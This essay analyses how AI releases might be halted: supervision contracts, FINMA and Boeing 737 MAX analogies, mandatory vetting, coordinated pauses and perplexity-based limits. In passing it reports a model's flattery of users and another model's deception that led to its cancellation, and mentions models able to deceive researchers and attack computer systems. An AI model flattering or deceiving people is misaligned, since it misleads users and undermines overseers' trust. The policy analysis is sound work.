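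A company could publish the two times and its rule now, on its own. The stop would need a contract, which would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to sign wouldn't be penalised. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a company facing a stop on years of work can withdraw or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, and expect that a law will eventually be necessary. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting the idea.

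### Credit Suisse and the Boeing 737 MAX

Bank supervision offers the proposal some support because it also began by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house to settle payments among themselves. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the result, and suspended or expelled it if it failed the examination. But members had strong reasons to accept this, because one bank's collapse could start a run on the others and an expelled bank lost a service it needed. An AI company that left a supervision contract would lose much less, unless its customers or cloud providers stopped doing business with it.

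Modern bank supervisors can do anything from writing a letter to withdrawing a licence, and they use the milder powers far more often. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, mostly used its milder powers at Credit Suisse for years. According to FINMA's December 2023 report on the case, the regulator carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022, identified 382 points that needed action, and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. The bank still collapsed in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over in a rescue arranged over a weekend.

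FINMA never used its strongest power, perhaps because closing one of the world's largest banks could have caused the panic that supervision is meant to prevent. It later asked for powers it lacked, including the power to fine banks and hold individual managers responsible. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry partly blamed FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

A supervisor therefore needs strong powers that it can use without causing a disaster. Before a launch, an AI supervisor would be in a better position than FINMA, because a company can hold a new model for two weeks while its customers keep using the old one. Once hospitals and banks depend on the new model, the supervisor would face a problem closer to FINMA's and might hesitate for the same reason.

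The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator lets a company check itself. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had too few specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorised Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing rated a mistaken activation as less than catastrophic, so the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not rule out the design. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

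A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after the sensor failed. The FAA warned pilots but did not ground the aircraft. That December, its own analysts estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the EU had done so.

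Boeing did not pay the FAA, so a pooled fund would not have solved this. The FAA relied on Boeing for expertise and was slow to use a power it clearly had. It had financial independence but not enough technical independence by NASA's tests for its own software checkers. An AI supervisor who can read only the company's own test reports would have the same weakness.

### The case for mandatory vetting

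In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that frontier models should need US government clearance before release, as medicines and nuclear technology do. Companies can withdraw from voluntary tests at any time. CAISI has a budget of only $15 million a year. If it examined 30 models a year and did nothing else, it could spend $500,000 on each. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million.

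The case also rests on how the government stopped Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness, which the company reported to officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests. The government then suspended the model without a systematic evaluation, and later lifted the order without explaining what had changed. It took no similar action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers about as capable. Sexton argues that the government therefore already has a kind of veto, and that a law could make its use predictable and fair.

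Anthropic takes a similar position. It objected to the June order but believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair and clear legal process based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, almost no company could release a new model. A vetting law would therefore have to specify how serious a weakness must be to justify halting a release.

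Letting an outside body stop a release can be worthwhile even if that body also makes mistakes. The imaginary company in the previous section has five reviewers who share a blind spot, and it stops a release when two of them object. They miss 10.9 per cent of dangerous models. If an outside body runs its own tests, catches half of the dangerous models they miss, and wrongly stops one safe model in 20, missed dangers fall to about 5.5 per cent, while false alarms rise from 2.3 to 7.2 per cent. If one model in 100 is dangerous, this trade is worthwhile when a missed danger is more than about 90 times as bad as a false alarm. If the outsiders only read the company's reports, they share its blind spot and add little except false alarms.

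Sexton considers two ways to organise the vetting. CAISI could decide, which is simple and gives the decision-makers easier access to classified information, or the government could license private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would use private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the AI companies would pay the auditors, and Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block it.

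Audits have some support in both parties. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, called on Congress to require outside audits of companies' safety claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Buchanan also advises Anthropic.

### The case against a government veto

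A government could use a safety veto to punish a company over a separate dispute. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Tom's Hardware reports that a federal judge called this "Orwellian", though an appeals court denied a motion from Anthropic in April. Less than three months later, the government suspended Fable 5. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the suspension order, but the order gave no details that would rule it out.

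With a licensing law, officials could have held back Anthropic's next model until the company gave in, and called it a safety decision. Supporters of vetting answer that officials can already do much the same through export controls, with fewer limits. That answer holds only if the licensing law itself limits officials. A law that let the executive block any model it considered dangerous would give political pressure a firmer legal basis. Officials would find it harder to disguise a political order if they had to give written reasons, meet a published standard and defend the decision quickly in court.

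Companies may also capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. On 21 May 2026, Trump postponed an earlier draft of the June order an hour before he was due to sign it. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Both versions were voluntary, but the draft gave the government access to models for 90 days, while the order he signed 12 days later allowed at most 30. The timing doesn't prove that the calls caused the change.

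Large companies can also welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of this strategy. Vetting only the few most capable models would protect small companies, but it wouldn't stop the largest ones from lobbying. Private auditors don't solve the problem either if each company chooses and pays its own.

Delay is another problem. Sexton, who favours vetting, concedes that the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision, while AI companies release new models every few months. A fixed time limit would help, but the law would have to specify what happens when it expires. If the company may then release the model, an understaffed regulator will let dangerous models through without reviewing them. If the company must keep waiting, the regulator can block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. One compromise is to let the company go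 ahead by default, but allow the regulator a single extension if it can name a specific unanswered question.

The most serious objection is that the government could gain power over who gets the strongest models. The June order invites developers to choose with the government which "trusted partners" will have early access. According to Reporter.gr, CNBC reported in July that the White House could gain a decisive say in that choice. Deciding which banks, armies and software companies receive a model first would give the government much more power than a safety check does. Görgen also criticises the choice of a spy agency as the tester. The NSA has the expertise, but it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

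Separating the two decisions would reduce this danger. An independent technical body could decide whether a model is dangerous, and the government could order a stop only after such a finding, for a limited period and subject to court review. Officials would then need evidence that convinced people outside the government before they could stop a model. They could still ignore a finding they disliked, so the technical body would need the power to order a short emergency stop itself, perhaps for a week or two.

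Secrecy would remain a problem, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous may help an attacker. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest letting the authorities classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence. Under that rule, the public would know how many models the US administration has rejected, who rejected each one, and when the restrictions end, even if it could not yet read the reasons.

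## Does stopping help if competitors continue?

When the US government took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale, although Sexton considers that model about as capable. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could try GPT-5.5 instead. A company that stops its own release has the same problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited competitors' behaviour when loosening their promises to stop.

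### What one company's halt can prevent

Suppose one company halts a release, but a rival will release an equally dangerous model with probability r. If an attacker needs only one such model, the halt prevents at most a share 1 − r of the risk, or one fifth when r is 0.8. The company bears the full loss from stopping whether or not the rival releases its model.

r rises quickly as the number of rivals grows. The table assumes that each rival still in the race has a 50% chance of releasing such a model, independently of the others.

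| Rivals that have not stopped | Chance that at least one releases (r) | Most that the halt can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The basic case for stopping together is that each rival that joins a halt doubles the share of the risk the halt can prevent. Real companies watch one another, so one company's halt may make another's more or less likely.

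A rival's release replaces the benefits of the missing model as well as its dangers. In the earlier example of a high-harm release, society gained 100 and lost 150 on average. If r is 0.8, holding the model back changes the outcome only one time in five. Society is then 50 better off, which makes an average gain of 10 per halt. The company loses its sales every time, so competition explains well why it won't stop. Competition is a weaker argument that the company shouldn't stop, because society still gains a little on average when it does.

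Stopping may also cost the company less than it fears. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't panic, though one day's price is weak evidence because other news moves shares too.

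The formula treats the two models as interchangeable. That is roughly true for someone who wants help writing malicious software. But the flattery in the GPT-4o update and the deception that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra were faults of those particular models, and a rival's launch would not have reproduced them. If a share s of the risk belongs to one model alone, halting that model can prevent

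s + (1 − s)(1 − r)

of the total. With s = 0.4 and r = 0.8, that is 52 per cent instead of 20.

A halt can also give defenders time, even if the rival is certain to release its model later. Suppose the organisations with early access to a model fix 5 per cent of the remaining serious software flaws each week. In nine weeks, the length of Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview, they would fix 37 per cent of the original flaws. An attacker who gets a similar model in the tenth week would have fewer flaws to exploit.

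Amodei relies mostly on the example a company sets. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Setting an example seems to work for measures that require little sacrifice. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Delaying a model is a much larger sacrifice. OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Anthropic announced the six-week delay, but proposed shared limits rather than a matching delay.

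Setting an example also has a drawback, because it works best for a company near the front, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can lead on safety too, and that it draws others into both the superintelligence race and the safety race.

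When one company drops back, the others have one fewer rival to beat. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can skip safety work to go faster and the first to finish wins. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. But the model assumes a single winner, and companies that release new AI models every few months may be under less pressure.

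### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. The pledge made no exception based on what competitors were doing. But it was voluntary, and the companies said their approaches might change.

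In April 2025, OpenAI changed its own rules so that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Under the conditions listed in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

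OpenAI can use this exception only after a rival has released a dangerous model, when r is no longer a guess, so it can't lower its safeguards just because it expects a rival to be reckless. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. If other companies adopted the same rule and each settled for safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, that company would in effect set the standard for everyone.

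In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment in its original policy to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. It predicted that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

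This argument goes further than the formula because it implies that a halt can increase the total risk if it moves users or influence to more dangerous developers. If a rival's model does twice as much harm per user, a halt increases total harm only when more than half of the users it turns away go to that rival. A company that holds back a new model usually keeps the old one in service, so few of its customers need to leave. But a company that stopped training new models for years could lose the money, staff and influence it uses to promote safety. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore a much better objection to a long pause in training than to a hold on one release.

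Anthropic retained a narrower promise. TIME reported in February that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This fits the formula, because a clear leader can stop for a while before anyone else can release an equivalent model. But Anthropic's leaders decide whether it is ahead. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise may seldom apply.

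Critics think Anthropic gave up its commitment just when it began to matter. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The promise was meant to restrain Anthropic when it had a lot to lose by stopping, and competition was always the most likely reason it would. When a company drops such a promise because competition gets tougher, its rivals also have less reason to risk making one.

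On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement says Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

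Anthropic has stopped several times since February, including a halt of several weeks to its riskier training that summer. Those halts count in its favour, but they were all voluntary. The critics are concerned about what it will do when stopping is expensive and nobody can hold it to a promise.

### Stopping or slowing down together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a way for AI developers to coordinate halts. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The pause could rest on public pressure alone, on a contract among the developers, on a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or on a law.

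Under this scheme, OpenAI's conclusion in August 2026 that its Astra models might have Critical hacking abilities could have stopped related work at Anthropic and Google as well, so no company would have fallen far behind the others.

But false alarms would do more harm, because one company's mistaken test result would stop related work at all of them. The companies would also have reasons to misuse the tests. A company that has fallen behind loses least from a general pause, so it might be quick to report a doubtful result, while one about to launch might avoid a test it expects to fail. A shared auditor would reduce both problems.

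In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary (Fortune, 2026), because society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which may be why both OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the letter.

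Amodei went further in the first of his two essays on pacing, published on 12 September, proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian countries such as China. He did not propose halting training. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computer systems in ways that researchers could usefully study. Today's models do both, so researchers could learn a great deal in an extra year or two.

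In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He proposes a law that combines risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and thresholds that a company may not pass without better safety measures.

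Only some of these proposals affect releases. Government agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a dangerous model. The speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor, applies mainly to work inside the company. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

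Anthropic's six-week delay moves pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is half of that lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. The Associated Press account on WPXI mentions only the training delay, so the hold on releases is less certain.

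Jakub Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would set a common limit for all developers. They would promise not to train models beyond it until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For N pieces of text, where the model gave the correct piece i a probability of pᵢ,

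log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores of OpenAI's models on its main test data, where a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, it began to get solutions to open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

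If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct piece a probability of 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for a model scoring 0.76 and about 50 per cent for one scoring 0.70. An improvement that seems small can therefore separate models with very different abilities, so companies would have to measure perplexity precisely and on the same text. At present they use different test data. OpenAI's comes from its internal code, and outsiders can't check the results, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out.

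Pachocki acknowledges other weaknesses. Perplexity doesn't show what tasks a model can do, and letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without changing its score. A company could respect the limit and still release something dangerous. Publishing scores may also encourage racing, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. OpenAI published its scores anyway because it judged shared safety measures more urgent than keeping its position secret.

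Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than let people lose control of their future. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Yet the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, so a careful company still can't know whether the others have stopped.

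Amodei wants that assurance to come from law, while OpenAI would rely on agreement among the companies. His approach is more likely to bind a company that doesn't want to join, but it depends on Congress and the president. Some politicians consider both proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

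### Lost benefits, China and antitrust law

Amodei makes the strongest case against delay. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, slowing the whole field by a year could lead to many deaths that AI would have prevented. Holding back one release for a few weeks does far less harm, because patients and researchers can keep using the company's older model or a rival's new one.

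The objection about China also applies mostly to slowing the field. According to the Indian Express, Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down on their own while Chinese developers are free to advance. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and more protection against theft, and thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, because a full global pause would be hard to verify.

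Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Holding back a release may not reduce the lead at all. Chinese developers can train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, but only if they have access to those models. A company that withholds a model from customers but keeps using it for research might even increase its lead.

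Antitrust law is an obstacle only when companies stop together. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. They say that on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's first essay, the companies illegally agreed to slow down. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They also say subscribers would get less for their money.

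The US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price because it feared that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. A contract to delay new models could face the same difficulty. However, the plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and executives praising an essay on the same day doesn't necessarily show one. Musk even doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from release instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

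*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company choosing to slow down. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to cover "certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said that the work didn't need to wait for one (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026). The lawsuit therefore gives no company a reason to go ahead with a release it considers dangerous. It does threaten coordinated pauses that rely on a contract, though a law requiring the pause would largely avoid this problem.

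President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why executives wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month he again opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His opposition makes a law or a waiver harder to get, even after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. However, his administration has intervened in some individual releases, suspending Fable 5 and asking OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

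Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked the reasoning behind such caution. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who want to develop it safely should do so in the open. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would slow down, so Huang has a financial interest in their not doing so. His point about openness applies to individual releases, because outsiders can find faults in a released model that its developer missed. A limited release to outside testers would provide some of that scrutiny and still let the company withdraw the model.
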